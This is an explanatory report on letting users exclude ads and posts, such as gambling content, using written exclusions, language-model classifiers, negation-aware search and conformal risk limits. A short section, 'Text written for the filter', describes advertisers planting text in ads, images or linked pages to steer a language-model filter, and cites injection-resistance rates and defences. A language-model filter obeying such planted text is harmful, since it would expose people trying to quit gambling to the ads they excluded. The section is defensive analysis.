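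A platform could fix this by listing what it hid. The list should be in the settings, where people have to look for it, and should describe items in words, such as "12 ads from sportsbooks, 3 from a prediction market, 1 from a counselling charity". Someone who wanted the charity's ad could restore it with a tap.

Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues suggest other ways to give users more control, such as showing a "view anyway" prompt in place of a hidden post or letting users set their own toxicity threshold. The prompt would suit a rude comment, but a good opt-out from betting ads would omit it, because a button that opens the ad would be another temptation for someone trying not to bet.

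### What an opt-out reveals about health

To follow a user's reason for an exclusion, a platform has to know or guess it, and the guess may be sensitive. Excluding alcohol, gambling or weight loss may suggest an addiction or an eating disorder. Excluding parenting may suggest a lost pregnancy. The more accurately the platform infers the reason, the more its record resembles a medical file, which the user may never have agreed to create.

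People have good reason to worry about the privacy of this data. In the University of Queensland's *Not so private* (2025), Giselle Newton, who leads a study of social media ads for sexual and reproductive health, says people think of such data as "very personal and private". Deseret News reported in 2022 that Google's limits on sensitive topics, at launch, didn't reduce the data it collected about users, though Google said it barred advertisers from targeting people by health condition. A leaked list of people who had excluded gambling would be valuable to the illegal casinos that seek out self-excluded gamblers.

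The EU's General Data Protection Regulation bars companies from processing data about a person's health unless an exception applies, such as the person's explicit consent. In 2022 the EU's Court of Justice held that this protection also covers information that reveals a sensitive fact indirectly. An opt-out from gambling ads alone might fall outside the rule, since many people opt out only because they are tired of the ads. A company would find it much harder to defend storing an inference that the user is probably a recovering addict.

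Asking users for their reason, with their explicit consent, would give a company a clearer legal basis than guessing. Some people would welcome the chance to explain, but the question has to be optional because others would rather keep seeing the ads than tell Meta about a miscarriage.

Users reveal less when a platform asks what to hide than when it asks why. Someone can reject maternity wear and accept pregnancy-loss support without confirming that anything happened to them. Those choices could still suggest a loss, so the answers need protection too. The platform could keep them on the user's phone, where the app would do the filtering, and use them only for that.

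That last restriction would also apply to well-meant uses. The platform can show the man a counselling service's ad if it would have reached him anyway, but sending it because he opted out of gambling would mean targeting him on a guess about his health.

### Advertisers and creators who followed the rules

An opt-out applied beyond its category also affects advertisers who did nothing wrong. A brewery may lose part of the audience for an alcohol-free beer it developed for people who want to drink less. A brokerage that followed every rule on financial advertising may lose part of its audience because a model rates trading as similar to gambling. In the day-trading example, 78 of the 100 people who excluded gambling wouldn't have minded seeing the brokerage's ad. Neither company could have learned this from the published categories, and a competitor whose ad scored slightly lower would gain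 the lost audience.

The companies can fairly complain about secrecy and inconsistency, but their complaint about lost viewers is weaker. An advertiser has no claim to the attention of someone who has asked not to see its ads, and it generally doesn't pay for ads the platform doesn't show.

The platform should keep how it interprets an opt-out separate from its rules for advertisers. A mental health professional who posted about underweight people received a severe strike and a 30-day ban from Meta on posting ads or going live. Extending an opt-out to cover a post should never lead to a penalty like that, because the person who posted it hasn't broken a rule.

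Platforms could also tell an advertiser when they treat its ad as similar to gambling for people who have opted out, explain which feature decided this, and let the advertiser contest it. The brokerage might show that its app doesn't allow rapid trading. This would help dishonest advertisers avoid the filter somewhat, but less if the deciding feature is hard to fake.

Creators are harder to protect, because a person who writes about recovery may post every day and has no account manager to ask. A platform could show these creators how many users' opt-outs hid a post, provided the number is large enough that nobody can identify those users.

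## Filters that read an exclusion written in the user's own words

A user can write that they have given up betting but would still like to see ads for counselling, a distinction that a switch labelled "gambling" can't record. Language models can now check an ad against a written exclusion like this. A filter built this way doesn't need a category for everything a user might want to avoid, so it could cover products that no taxonomy lists and wording that word filters would miss.

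### From a sentence to a decision

The design has four steps:

1. The user writes what they want to avoid and, if they like, why.
2. A language model turns this into criteria, which the user can edit.
3. A model checks each item's text, image and destination (the page it opens) against the criteria.
4. The user looks at what the filter hid and corrects its mistakes.

Suppose the person who stopped gambling writes, "I've quit betting. Don't show me anything that lets me put money on a result. Ads for help are fine." The model might produce three criteria:

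- Hide an item if it, or the page it opens, lets people stake money on an outcome.
- Hide an item if it promotes a company that takes such stakes.
- Show offers of help with gambling, unless a betting company is behind them.

Here is how the four ads from the earlier example would fare:

| Ad | What the model finds | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Sportsbook | Odds on tonight's match | Hide |
| Contracts app | A page selling contracts that pay $1 if the home team wins | Hide |
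| Running shoes | Shoes and a price | Show |
| Recovery service | The word "gambling", a helpline and no way to stake money | Show |

All four decisions are right, while the category filter let the contracts app through. The user never mentioned prediction markets, but the criterion covers the app because it describes what the app lets people do. The company can't change that without giving up its business.

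The model may need to check where the ad leads. If the app's ad showed only a football and the words "Know the game?", a model that checked only the ad would have no basis for applying the user's exclusion.

A day-trading app would still be an unclear case, because a share price is a kind of outcome. The filter could prompt the user about it once and add the answer to the criteria.

### Classifiers that take their rules in writing

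An ordinary classifier learns a category from thousands of labelled examples and must be retrained if the category changes. The third step needs a classifier that takes the category's definition as text each time it runs.

OpenAI released two of these filters in October 2025 under the name gpt-oss-safeguard. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* explains that the company developed the approach by rewarding a model when its labels matched those of human experts. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* announced the addition of ready-made policies for protecting teenagers.

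*SingGuard* (2026) describes a similar model that judges images as well as text. *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Moderator* (2026) describes another, which has a fast mode and a slower one that writes out its reasoning. This model is small enough to run on devices with little computing power, so a phone might be able to apply a sensitive exclusion without sending it to the platform.

In *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025), OpenAI gave its models several policies at once and counted an answer as correct only if every label was right. The larger gpt-oss-safeguard model scored 46.3%, compared with 32.5% for the model it was built from. Accuracy on each policy can be much higher than this combined score. With five policies, a model that got each one right 86% of the time, independently, would get all five right only 47% of the time. Errors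 would add up in the same way for a user with five exclusions.

OpenAI also found that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still perform better than one that reads a written policy. A platform might therefore use a trained classifier for gambling, which many people exclude, and a policy-reading one for rarer requests.

In a newer test, *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026) labelled 4,000 posts from the social network Bluesky by hand, using its moderation rules, and then asked several models to do the same. In a random sample of 1,000 posts, about 27 broke the rules. Gemini 3.5, the best model, found 67% of these with a precision of 55%. Bluesky's own system raised no false alarms but found only 12%. These percentages are rough because the sample contained so few harmful posts.

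When the models got only a short description of each label, they flagged far too many posts. Adding detailed rules and exceptions roughly halved the share they flagged. Bluesky's full policy was about 3,000 words, but most users will write only a sentence or two. The model that drafts the criteria has to supply the missing detail and may get it wrong.

Training a model to read policies doesn't guarantee that it will apply them well. Shieldstral, a safety model designed to work with different policies, flagged 34% of a random sample of posts under Bluesky's rules, though fewer than 3% broke those rules. The general-purpose model it was built from flagged about 10%.

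### A week with DiscomfortFilter

*Filtering Discomforting Recommendations with Large Language Models* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2024) presents DiscomfortFilter, a tool for rules that people write for themselves, unlike Bluesky's rules, which are the same for everyone.

They began by interviewing 15 people about "Not Interested" buttons. Thirteen found the options too vague, and eleven worried that the button would permanently remove something they wanted to hide only for a while. One participant liked horror content during the day but hated getting it at night.

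DiscomfortFilter is a browser extension for Zhihu, a Chinese question-and-answer site. It compares the posts a person clicks with those they ignore on the same screen, and uses the differences to describe their apparent interests. A chatbot discusses this description with the person and proposes rules in plain language. A language model checks each recommended post against the active rules, and the extension removes any that match.

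In a trial, 24 people used the tool for a week, then each labelled ten posts the filter had hidden and ten it had shown. Of the 240 hidden posts, 173 were ones the person wanted to avoid, a precision of 72%. Of the 240 shown posts, 32 should have been hidden. The filter therefore hid 173 of the 205 unwanted posts in the sample, which the researchers report as a recall of 84%.

This recall figure is misleading, because people labelled equal numbers of hidden and shown posts while the filter showed far more than it hid. On average, it hid 124 posts per person and showed 969. Applying the sample's error rates to those totals gives:

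| Posts per person in a week | Hidden | Shown |
|---|---|---|
| Unwanted | 89 | 129 |
| Wanted | 35 | 840 |

By this estimate, the filter caught 89 of 218 unwanted posts, a recall of about 41%. It also hid 35 posts the person would have liked to see.

Seven participants noticed that the filter applied their rules more broadly than they intended. One woman asked not to see posts about relationships between mothers-in-law and daughters-in-law, and the filter also hid posts from a novel she liked. She found them in the list of hidden posts and added an exception for fiction. The fourth step should work this way, but she had to check the list to discover the mistake.

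The share of posts that each rule removed fell over the first five days. Liu and colleagues think Zhihu recommended fewer unwanted posts because people were no longer seeing and clicking on them. If so, a filter outside the recommender can also weaken the viewing and click history that leads to substitution. But the study had no comparison group, and some topics may have faded from the news anyway.

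### A stricter judge that can see pictures

DiscomfortFilter processes only text. *Transparent and Controllable Recommendation Filtering via Multimodal Multi-Agent Collaboration* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a successor, MAP-V, that also processes images and tries to keep rules from being applied too broadly.

In MAP-V, a vision model describes a post's picture, including any words in it. A second model decides whether to hide the post by comparing that description, the title, the preview text and the tags with the user's rules. It is instructed to rely only on words and details that are present, never on what a post might imply. If the user objects to a decision, a third model suggests a narrower rule or an exception.

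The researchers tested it on 473 confusing posts from Zhihu and Xiaohongshu, a Chinese lifestyle app. Two experts had decided that 92 of them should be hidden.

| Filter | Unwanted posts hidden, of 92 | Acceptable posts hidden, of 381 |
|---|---|---|
| Keywords | 19 | 63 |
| Text-only language model, copying DiscomfortFilter's method | 68 | 202 |
| Text and images, with one model doing everything | 80 | 324 |
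| MAP-V without images | 13 | 6 |
| MAP-V | 80 | 52 |

Adding images helped find unwanted posts, but a single model that both described the images and judged the posts hid nearly everything. MAP-V, which divides these tasks, found just as many unwanted posts and made 52 false alarms instead of 324. Its precision was 61% on a set of posts chosen to be difficult, so about two of every five posts it hid should have been shown.

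The version without images did worse than a keyword filter at finding unwanted posts, probably because it was banned from making inferences and the text of a disguised post rarely contains explicit proof. The ban could also keep a model from applying "no gambling" to the contracts app. "Anything that lets me put money on a result" is safer wording if the model has the app's terms, but MAP-V doesn't open links to get them.

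In one of its successes, MAP-V hid a disguised ad presented as a video diary about a couple queuing for grilled fish. The title looked innocent, but the vision model detected tarot cards and thermal bags with cat ears, which suggested product placement.

The filter missed a set of outfit photographs of an extremely thin model, although the user had asked to avoid "appearance anxiety". The caption was a cheerful remark about the weather. The post closely resembles the eating-disorder-adjacent posts in Meta's study of teenagers, where the harm is in the picture and no single detail breaks a rule.

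### MAP-V in daily use

Nineteen people then used MAP-V for seven days. It hid 5,103 of the 66,603 posts they came across, and they reversed 181 of those decisions. Zhang and colleagues count every other hidden post as correct, which gives a precision of 96%. They count a miss only when someone added a new filter by hand, which gives a recall of 73%.

Both figures are probably too high. People scroll past many posts they dislike without writing a rule, and they may not check each hidden post. The researchers say a random audit supported their method but give no figures for it.

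The rules themselves may be the most useful result. Across the 19 people, 746 different rules hid at least one post, and more than half of these hid only one or two. The 20 rules that hid the most posts accounted for less than a third of all hidden posts. Some of the 746 surely overlap, but a menu of five or even 50 topics could not have expressed most of them.

A few rules also caused many of the mistakes. Users reversed 18 of the 42 decisions made under one rule, about a tenth of all reversals in the study. A platform could look for rules like this and ask the users who wrote them to reword them.

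### Editable interests on Instagram and Facebook

A browser extension can hide a post, but the platform still chooses what to recommend. *CLEAR* (Guo, Mirghaderi and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that Meta has built into its recommenders. It works on four parts of Instagram and Facebook, and Instagram users reach it through the "Your Algorithm" and "Tune Your Explore" controls.

A language model reads a user's recent activity and proposes interests in ordinary words, such as "painting". CLEAR keeps an interest only if enough of the user's past activity supports it. Users can then add or suppress interests. Meta stores these choices separately from its own guesses and gives them priority until the user changes them, so watching more videos shouldn't cancel a suppression.

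Meta asked 393 people to check 7,261 of the interests it displayed, and they rated about 88.5% accurate. The reasons they gave for rejecting the others were:

- They had viewed the content without being interested in it (41%).
- The interest had been temporary (29%).
- They had no interest in the subject (21%).
- Other reasons (about 9%).

These answers support giving users' stated preferences priority over watch time, because people do look at things they don't want more of. But this explained only about one in 21 of the interests displayed, so behaviour was usually a decent guide. Meta didn't report separate figures for subjects such as gambling, where behaviour might be a much worse guide.

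CLEAR responds well when users ask for more of something. On average, users got a matching video the same day for 79.6% of the interests they had just added.

The evidence on suppression is harder to interpret. Meta already filtered suppressed interests, and it tested an extra penalty on similar videos to keep them from replacing the filtered ones. In a randomized trial, suppressed interests reappeared 11.8% less often on the same day with the penalty than without it, and 24% less often after 28 days.

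Guo and colleagues don't publish the underlying rates, which a person who wants to avoid a subject would need to know. If half of all suppressed interests came back within 28 days under the old filter, 38% would still come back under the new one. If 5% came back under the old filter, 3.8% would under the new one.

All of these results come from Meta. Outside researchers could check them by cloning accounts, as Kaplan and colleagues did on TikTok, and suppressing a topic on half of the clones. The researchers would need to judge for themselves whether each video is about that topic, because a platform's own count would miss any betting video the platform failed to recognise.

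CLEAR also falls short of a full written exclusion. It turns what the user types into an interest, with no obvious place for a reason or an exception such as "but help with quitting is fine". The trials covered recommended content rather than ads. It still goes further than most consumer controls, which, according to Guo and colleagues, work on topics the service defines, accounts to follow or single items.

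### Writing a sentence, labelling examples or listing words

People may find it easier to point at things they dislike than to describe them. In a study of 37 undergraduates who weren't programmers, Wang, Yurechko and colleagues compared three ways of building a personal filter (*End User Authoring of Personalized Content Classifiers*, 2024).

The students imagined that they ran a YouTube channel whose videos on gun control had gone viral. Each labelled 100 comments "keep" or "remove", then had 15 minutes with each method:

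- labelling more comments, from which a classifier learned;
- writing rules based on keywords;
- describing unwanted comments to a language model.

The researchers tested each student's filters against that student's own 100 labels. Written descriptions caught the most unwanted comments, with recall about 23 percentage points higher than keyword rules and 21 points higher than labelling. Their precision was similar to that of keyword rules.

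Descriptions were also quick, coming within 5% of their best overall performance in about five minutes, but they hardly improved after that. Students struggled to explain fine distinctions, such as the difference between a threat and a comment that just used the word "shoot". One student pasted an unwanted comment into the instructions, and the model still didn't remove the comment.

No method was a clear favourite. Students found labelling easiest when they knew what they disliked but couldn't define it, and keywords easiest for a specific event, such as a bombing. Many combined methods by adding examples or word lists to their descriptions.

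Writing a description also requires looking at fewer examples, which matters for a former bettor. Students looked at an average of 53 comments when writing descriptions and 133 when labelling. Nobody trying to stop gambling should have to look through 133 betting ads first. They could start with a sentence and flag only the ads that get through. With enough flagged ads, a platform could set a statistical limit on its misses.

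The study was small, and every comment was political text in English. It used language models from 2024 or earlier. Newer ones may follow fine distinctions better, but that wouldn't help a student who couldn't put the distinction into words.

### Why a search for "not gambling" finds gambling

A platform that skips the criteria and searches directly for what the user wrote may show the very content the user asked to exclude. Recommenders already find posts by comparing embeddings, so it would take little extra work to turn "sport, but no betting" into an embedding and show the closest posts. But because the sentence contains the word "betting", its embedding is likely to be close to those of betting ads.

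The two numbers from the earlier example, for gambling appeal and connection with sport, illustrate this. Suppose the sentence becomes (0.7, 0.7) because it mentions both subjects. The sportsbook, at (1.0, 0.6), then scores 0.70 + 0.42 = 1.12, and the running shoes, at (0.1, 0.9), score 0.07 + 0.63 = 0.70.

Kim, Myung and Han (2026), in *E-SENS*, propose a simple remedy. A language model picks out the excluded idea, and the system subtracts some of each item's similarity to it:

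Score = similarity to the whole request − β × similarity to the excluded idea

If "betting" becomes (1, 0) and β is 0.5, the scores change as follows:

| Ad | "Sport, but no betting" | After the subtraction |
|---|---|---|
| Sportsbook | 1.12 | 0.62 |
| Contracts app | 1.015 | 0.54 |
| Running shoes | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| Recovery service | 0.49 | 0.14 |

The shoes now come first, but only just. The recovery service loses most of its score because it is also about gambling.

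Kim and colleagues tested the method on ExcluIR, a benchmark of requests such as "location of Friday Harbor Airport without bringing up Dayton International Airport". Each of the 3,452 requests has one right document and one excluded document in a collection of about 90,000. Four current embedding models put the right document in the top five about 94% of the time, but they also put the excluded one there 73% to 89% of the time.

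With β at 0.3, the excluded document appeared in the top five for 39% to 54% of requests, and the right document appeared almost as often as before. With β at 1, the excluded document almost never appeared, but the systems also missed many right documents. Some of these mentioned the excluded subject in passing, as a recovery service mentions gambling.

The same problem occurs with sound. *Omni-Embed-Audio* (2026) tested four models on searches for audio clips, using requests such as "male speech without a female voice". All four did better when the request was just "male speech".

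Another benchmark, NevIR, uses pairs of requests that differ only by a negation, and each request has its own correct document. *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (2025) explains that a system gets credit only if it ranks the documents correctly for both requests, so guessing succeeds 25% of the time. *NSFL* (2026) reports improving this score by 19% to 25% by exaggerating the difference between a document's scores for the two requests. Both this method and E-SENS use arithmetic to add the negation after the embedding model has failed to represent it.

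An exclusion filter can avoid most of this trouble by searching for "betting" instead of "not betting", because embedding search is good at finding things that resemble a request. The platform can collect everything close to "betting", then use a language model to separate the items to hide from those to keep, such as the recovery service.

### The cost of checking every item

This two-stage search would also save money. Majumdar and colleagues spent up to $49 to run Gemini 3.5 with written instructions on their 4,000 posts, or about 1.2 cents per post. At that price, checking 200 posts for one person each day would cost about $2.45, far too much for a free app.

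At best, giving the models past decisions as examples worked about as well as giving them the written policy. It cost 2.7 times as much with Gemini, because the model had to process all the example posts each time.

OpenAI uses smaller, faster classifiers to select content for its larger, policy-reading model to examine. This limits computing costs, but items the classifiers miss never reach the larger model. If the classifiers find 80% of the unwanted items and the larger model recognises 95% of those, the filter catches 76% overall.

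Platforms can also reuse results across users. If many people's exclusions depend on whether an ad lets them stake money, the platform needs to check this only once per ad. This works well for gambling but saves little work on the hundreds of rarely used rules that people wrote in the MAP-V trial. Reusing results is more practical for ads than for posts because far more people see each ad.

### Different answers to the same rule

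Two models can interpret the same rule differently. In the Bluesky study, the open models Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5 usually agreed. When they didn't, two of the researchers judged which model was right, and they often disagreed with each other. Their agreement was 0.27 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

The experts who labelled the MAP-V posts had a similar problem. They disagreed on 100 of the 473 posts and had to settle the labels by discussion.

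Disagreement between experts matters much less for a personal exclusion than for a platform's rules, because the user can decide what the exclusion covers, while someone has to impose a single answer for the whole platform. But a user who has spent weeks correcting a filter could lose that work when the platform switches to a new model that applies the same criteria differently. The platform could save each correction and check that the new model gets those items right before switching.

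### Text written for the filter

A language model receives both its instructions and the ad as text. An advertiser could exploit this by including words meant for the filter rather than for viewers. These words could be in a picture or on the linked page, so checking more of an ad also gives the advertiser more places to put them.

Policy-reading models aren't necessarily better at resisting this. In one test, OpenAI checked whether a user's message could get a model to write a phrase its operator had forbidden. The larger gpt-oss-safeguard model resisted 73% of the time and the smaller one 51%. The models they were built from did better, at 78% and 64%. This was a chat test, so the rates for labelling ads could be quite different.

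A platform can reduce the risk by having the model answer only narrow questions about an item, and by checking facts that wording can't change, such as whether the advertiser holds a gambling licence. It can also send any ad that appears to address the filter to a human reviewer, because an honest advertiser has no reason to write one.

### Testing a filter on disguises it hasn't met

A filter may do well on familiar examples but fail as soon as advertisers change their approach. A good test of whether it generalizes would have three features.

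A good test of these filters would use kinds of disguised ads that were left out of development. For gambling, researchers could develop the filter using sportsbook ads and misspelled words, then test it on betting companies' news sites and contracts on match results. Splitting all the ads at random wouldn't be enough, because the filter would already have been developed on every type. If the filter uses a language model, the model's training data may also include descriptions of a disguise, so the best test items would be tricks that appeared after the model was trained.

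A test of these filters would pair each disguised item with a harmless look-alike. An ad for a contracts app could be paired with one for an app that only reports election polls, and a betting company's news site with an ordinary sports site. As in NevIR, a filter would score only when it handled both items correctly, so one that hid everything would score zero. Suppose one filter hides 90% of the disguised ads and 60% of the look-alikes, while another hides 75% and 10%. If the mistakes are independent, the first gets 36% of the pairs right and the second about 68%.

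The person who wrote the exclusion would judge the results, because an expert can tell whether an ad offers a bet but not whether that user minds seeing alcohol-free beer.

None of the tests above had all three features:

| Test | Held out kinds of disguise | Harmless look-alikes | Who judged |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiscomfortFilter trial | No | No | Users |
| MAP-V test set | No | Yes, but not in pairs | Two experts |
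| MAP-V trial | No | No | Users, by appealing or adding filters |
| CLEAR suppression trial | No | No | Not the users |
| Bluesky posts | No | Yes, but not in pairs | Researchers |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | No | No | OpenAI's reference labels |
| Comparison of three methods | No | No | Users |

The Bluesky study included 1,000 posts that the network hadn't flagged but that closely resembled posts it had flagged. About 35% of them broke the rules. Given written rules, the four leading models found 84% to 88% of the violations, with a precision of 72% to 80%. That is encouraging, though the posts weren't necessarily disguised.

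MAP-V's test set included 38 posts whose pictures didn't match their text. The filter hid 13 of the 15 unwanted posts and 7 of the 23 others. Its designers built it with such mismatches in mind, so the result doesn't show how it would handle a trick they hadn't planned for.

A proper test would be difficult to run with people who are trying to stop gambling, because they would have to judge betting ads. Researchers could instead describe each ad to them in a sentence. This would work for an ad for a contracts app, but less well for an ad that is disguised visually.

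## Learning an exclusion from flagged items, with a guaranteed limit

People can flag unwanted items with a button such as "Not interested" or "Report" instead of describing what they want to avoid. A recommender can learn from those flags what to leave out, without a category or written rule. But someone trying to stop gambling has to be shown a betting video before they can flag it, so it matters how much the system can learn from a few flags.

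### Training on dislikes

Recommenders used to learn mainly from what people enjoyed. A model takes a user's history and gives each item a probability p of being the right one to recommend. In training, each item the user enjoyed adds a penalty of −log(p), which is large when p is low. The model learns to recommend such items, but it doesn't learn what to avoid.

At Google, Wang, Halpern and colleagues (2023), in *Learning from Negative User Feedback and Measuring Responsiveness for Sequential Recommenders*, added a second penalty for items that people disliked or skipped:

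Penalty for an unwanted item = −log(1 − p)

If the model gives a disliked video a probability of 90%, the new penalty is 2.3. At 20%, it is 0.22. In a huge catalogue most probabilities are tiny, and at one in a million the penalty's slope is about 1. Reusing the first penalty with its sign reversed would be simpler, but its slope is 1/p, which would be a million at that same probability and wrecks the training.

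On the homepage of a short-form content platform with billions of users, the change cut the dislike rate by 2.44% and repeated dislikes of the same creator by 9.6%. Adding dislikes to the user's history without the new penalty had no significant effect.

The effect looked much larger in 2,000 simulations, where an imaginary user watched a series of videos and either disliked the last one or didn't. After a dislike, the model recommended 60.8% less from the same cluster of content, compared with 22.7% less when dislikes appeared only in the history. But the simulations covered only the stage that gathers candidates, and on the live service, later stages already handled some of the dislikes. Many real dislikes probably concern a subject the person has never flagged before, so the model can't learn to avoid it from their earlier dislikes.

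Because dislikes are rare, newer methods use other signals too. *Beyond Positive Signals* (2026) includes skips in the model's description of each user. *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (2026) trains on questionnaire answers, and users reported less dissatisfaction in a week-long test.

### Predicting what someone will reject

*CoNRec* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to predict what shoppers on Taobao, a Chinese shopping site, will reject next. A filter then removes items that closely resemble the predictions. The paper's example is a shopper who dislikes bulky shoes and wired headphones. Blocking all footwear would remove too much, and the shopper has no "bulky" category to block.

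In a test with 20 products, one of which the shopper had rejected, the model identified the rejected product 69.5% of the time, compared with 34.5% for the best earlier method and 5% for random guessing. Predicting rejections from the whole catalogue was much harder. The model's list of 20 predictions included something the shopper rejected in the following week only 4.4% of the time. These tests used past data, so they don't show how shoppers would respond to the filter.

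In the study, a shopper's next rejection belonged to the category they disliked most only 7% of the time, because Taobao had already filtered out much of what they had rejected repeatedly. Similarly, if a former bettor stops flagging betting videos, the filter may simply be working, so the platform shouldn't treat the lack of flags as renewed interest.

The researchers also found that adding people's clicks and purchases to an existing language-model recommender lowered its accuracy in the 20-product test from 28.9% to 13.3%, because the long record of positive behaviour outweighed the few rejections. Two years of watching betting videos could likewise outweigh a former bettor's first ten flags.

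### Models that learn dislikes but don't use them

Training on negative feedback doesn't guarantee that a model will rank disliked items lower. Kim, Hwang and Park (2026), in *What Gets Measured Gets Managed*, tested six models designed for this purpose on five datasets. On four of them, the models ranked a liked item above a disliked one between 46% and 63% of the time, while random ranking would give 50%.

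The models' embeddings contained information about dislikes that their rankings didn't reflect. On product ratings from the website Epinions, one model ranked liked items above disliked ones 49% of the time, but a simple classifier using the same embeddings could tell them apart 73% of the time. The ranking multiplies matching numbers in the embeddings and adds the results with equal weight. The classifier can learn which results indicate dislike and give them negative weights.

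Developers had missed the problem because the usual tests give a model zero points for recommending a disliked item and zero for recommending one the user has never seen. Adding the classifier's output to one model's ranking score improved the results on four of the datasets, with little loss of relevance. (The "dislikes" in this study were low ratings, missing clicks and short views, so the models might do better or worse with deliberate flags.)

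### A threshold with a limit

Users of these methods can't know how much unwanted content will still get through. *You Don't Bring Me Flowers* (De Toni, Purificato and colleagues, 2025) sets a limit on that amount in advance. It uses conformal risk control, a statistical method developed in *Conformal Risk Control* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2022) to keep a model's average error below a chosen level.

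The risk of a recommendation set is the share of its items that the user flags:

Risk = flagged items ÷ items in the set

If one video in a set of 20 is flagged, the risk is 5%. The filter scores each item and keeps those at or above a threshold, λ. Any model can produce the scores, including one that reads a written exclusion.

To choose λ, the platform uses n past recommendation sets, each from a different user, and the flags those users gave. These are the calibration sets, and the platform must not have used them to train the model. It calculates what the average risk would have been at each threshold and picks the smallest λ for which:

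n/(n+1) × measured risk + 1/(n+1) ≤ limit

Suppose the limit is 1% and the platform has 999 calibration sets. The measured risks here are invented:

| Threshold | Measured risk | Left side of the rule | Within 1%? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.40% | 1.50% | No |
| 0.4 | 1.00% | 1.10% | No |
| 0.5 | 0.88% | 0.98% | Yes |
| 0.7 | 0.40% | 0.50% | Yes |

The platform would choose 0.5. A threshold of 0.7 would also meet the limit, but it would remove more harmless items.

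### Why the rule works

The proof imagines that the platform could already see the next user's set and flags:

1. With all n+1 sets, the platform could pick the smallest threshold at which their average risk is within the limit.
2. If the next set is no different in kind from the others, it is equally likely to be any of the n+1. Its expected risk at that threshold is therefore their average, which is within the limit.
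3. The platform can't see the next set, so it assumes the worst, that the user will flag everything in it. This adds 1/(n+1) to the average.
4. The threshold chosen under this assumption is at least as strict as the imaginary one. If a stricter threshold never increases the risk, the expected risk is still within the limit.

Angelopoulos and colleagues also show that, under some extra conditions, the rule isn't much stricter than it needs to be. With 999 calibration sets and a limit of 1%, the expected risk would be at least 0.8%.

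They tested the method on software that marks growths in medical images, with a limit of 10% on the share of each growth it missed. Over 1,000 random splits of the data, the average share missed was 9.87%, with a standard deviation of 1.14 percentage points, so many individual splits went over 10%. The guarantee covers the average over possible calibration data, so a platform that calibrates once may still exceed its limit.

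### When a stricter filter raises the risk

The fourth step doesn't always hold for the flagged share, because removing items can increase it, contrary to what De Toni and colleagues argue. If a set has 20 videos and the user would flag one, the risk is 5%. A stricter threshold that removes ten harmless videos and leaves the unwanted one raises the risk to 10%.

Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that the rule can exceed its limit by almost any amount when a stricter threshold sometimes increases the risk. They also give a fix, which De Toni and colleagues mention in a footnote. For each calibration set, the platform replaces the risk at a threshold with the highest risk at that threshold or any stricter one. The guarantee then holds, but the filter may have to remove much more.

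With enough data, a platform may not need the repair. Aldirawi, Li and Guo (2026), in *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses*, show that when a platform chooses among m thresholds, the excess over the limit is on the order of √(log(m)/n). For 100 thresholds and 999 calibration sets, that expression is about 7 percentage points, far too much for a 1% limit. With a million sets it is about 0.2 points. (These figures ignore a constant factor.)

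### How much data a personal limit needs

We can rearrange the rule to find the highest measured risk it allows:

Measured risk ≤ limit − (1 − limit)/n

With 999 calibration sets and a limit of 1%, the measured risk can be at most about 0.9%. With 99 sets, it must be zero. With fewer than 99, the 1/(n+1) term alone is more than 1%, so no threshold qualifies, even if nobody flagged anything. The method then uses the strictest threshold, which may remove everything.

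A large platform can easily find 999 users, but calibrating a 1% limit on one person's own flags takes at least 99 sets from that person. At 20 videos per set, that is 1,980 videos, or about 13 days of viewing for the median user in De Toni and colleagues' data, who watched 4,623 videos in a month. With exactly 99 sets, a threshold would qualify only if it removed every video the person had flagged. A 0.1% limit would need 999 sets, or more than four months of viewing. By then the person's interests may have changed, and the early sets would no longer resemble the next one.

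A 1% limit is also fairly weak. It allows two flagged videos in every 200, and the TikTok accounts that Kaplan and colleagues gave no particular interest got only about three betting videos in 200. Someone trying to stop gambling might reasonably want a limit of 0.1%.

### What people flag on Kuaishou

De Toni and colleagues tested their method with data from Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video app, collected in April and May 2022. Users could press "Do not recommend" or "Report". Only about 29% had flagged anything, and the researchers kept those, which left 7,601 users after further filtering. Even these people rarely used the buttons:

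| Share of videos flagged | Users | Percentage of users |
|---|---|---|
| Under 0.1% | 4,569 | 60.1% |
| 0.1% to 0.3% | 1,909 | 25.1% |
| 0.3% to 1% | 827 | 10.9% |
| 1% or more | 296 | 3.9% |

So more than 95% flagged at most one video in 100, and they would have met a 1% limit without any filter. Many probably skipped videos they disliked instead of flagging them, since flagging took several taps. If a person flags one unwanted video in ten, a 1% limit on flagged videos allows 10% of the feed to be unwanted. The guarantee is therefore much more useful to people who flag consistently.

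Watch time couldn't fill in the missing flags. People left many flagged videos almost at once and watched others to the end, and they did much the same with unflagged videos.

Kuaishou showed about 8% of users a video again after they flagged it. A missing label can't explain this, because Kuaishou had the user's own flag on that exact video. Such cases were only about 0.1% of all repeated videos, but a simple list of flagged items would have prevented them.

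### Filling the gaps with familiar videos

A filter can meet its limit by leaving almost nothing to watch. In an example from De Toni and colleagues, a recommender gives item D a score of 5 and three other items a score of 1. If the user would flag D, only a threshold above 5 removes it, and that threshold also removes the other three.

A former bettor could realistically face this problem. If the score predicts watch time, betting videos may score highest, and the filter would remove gardening and cooking videos before them. A score that predicts whether the user will flag an item would work better, but the researchers point out that no score completely rules out the problem.

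The method fills the gaps with videos the user has already seen and didn't flag. This is mostly safe, since only 0.11% of the repeated videos in the Kuaishou data got a flag on the second viewing but not the first. Users had generally skipped these the first time, watching for an average of half a second. The method therefore reuses a video only if the user watched more than a set share of it.

The researchers tested sets of 20 videos using data from 5,657 users. They compared removing risky videos with replacing them, using scores from four models. Both approaches kept the measured risk at or below the limit. When the researchers allowed replacements that people hadn't watched at all, the risk exceeded the limit. Allowing only videos that people had watched at least half of, or all of, kept the risk within the limit but left fewer replacements.

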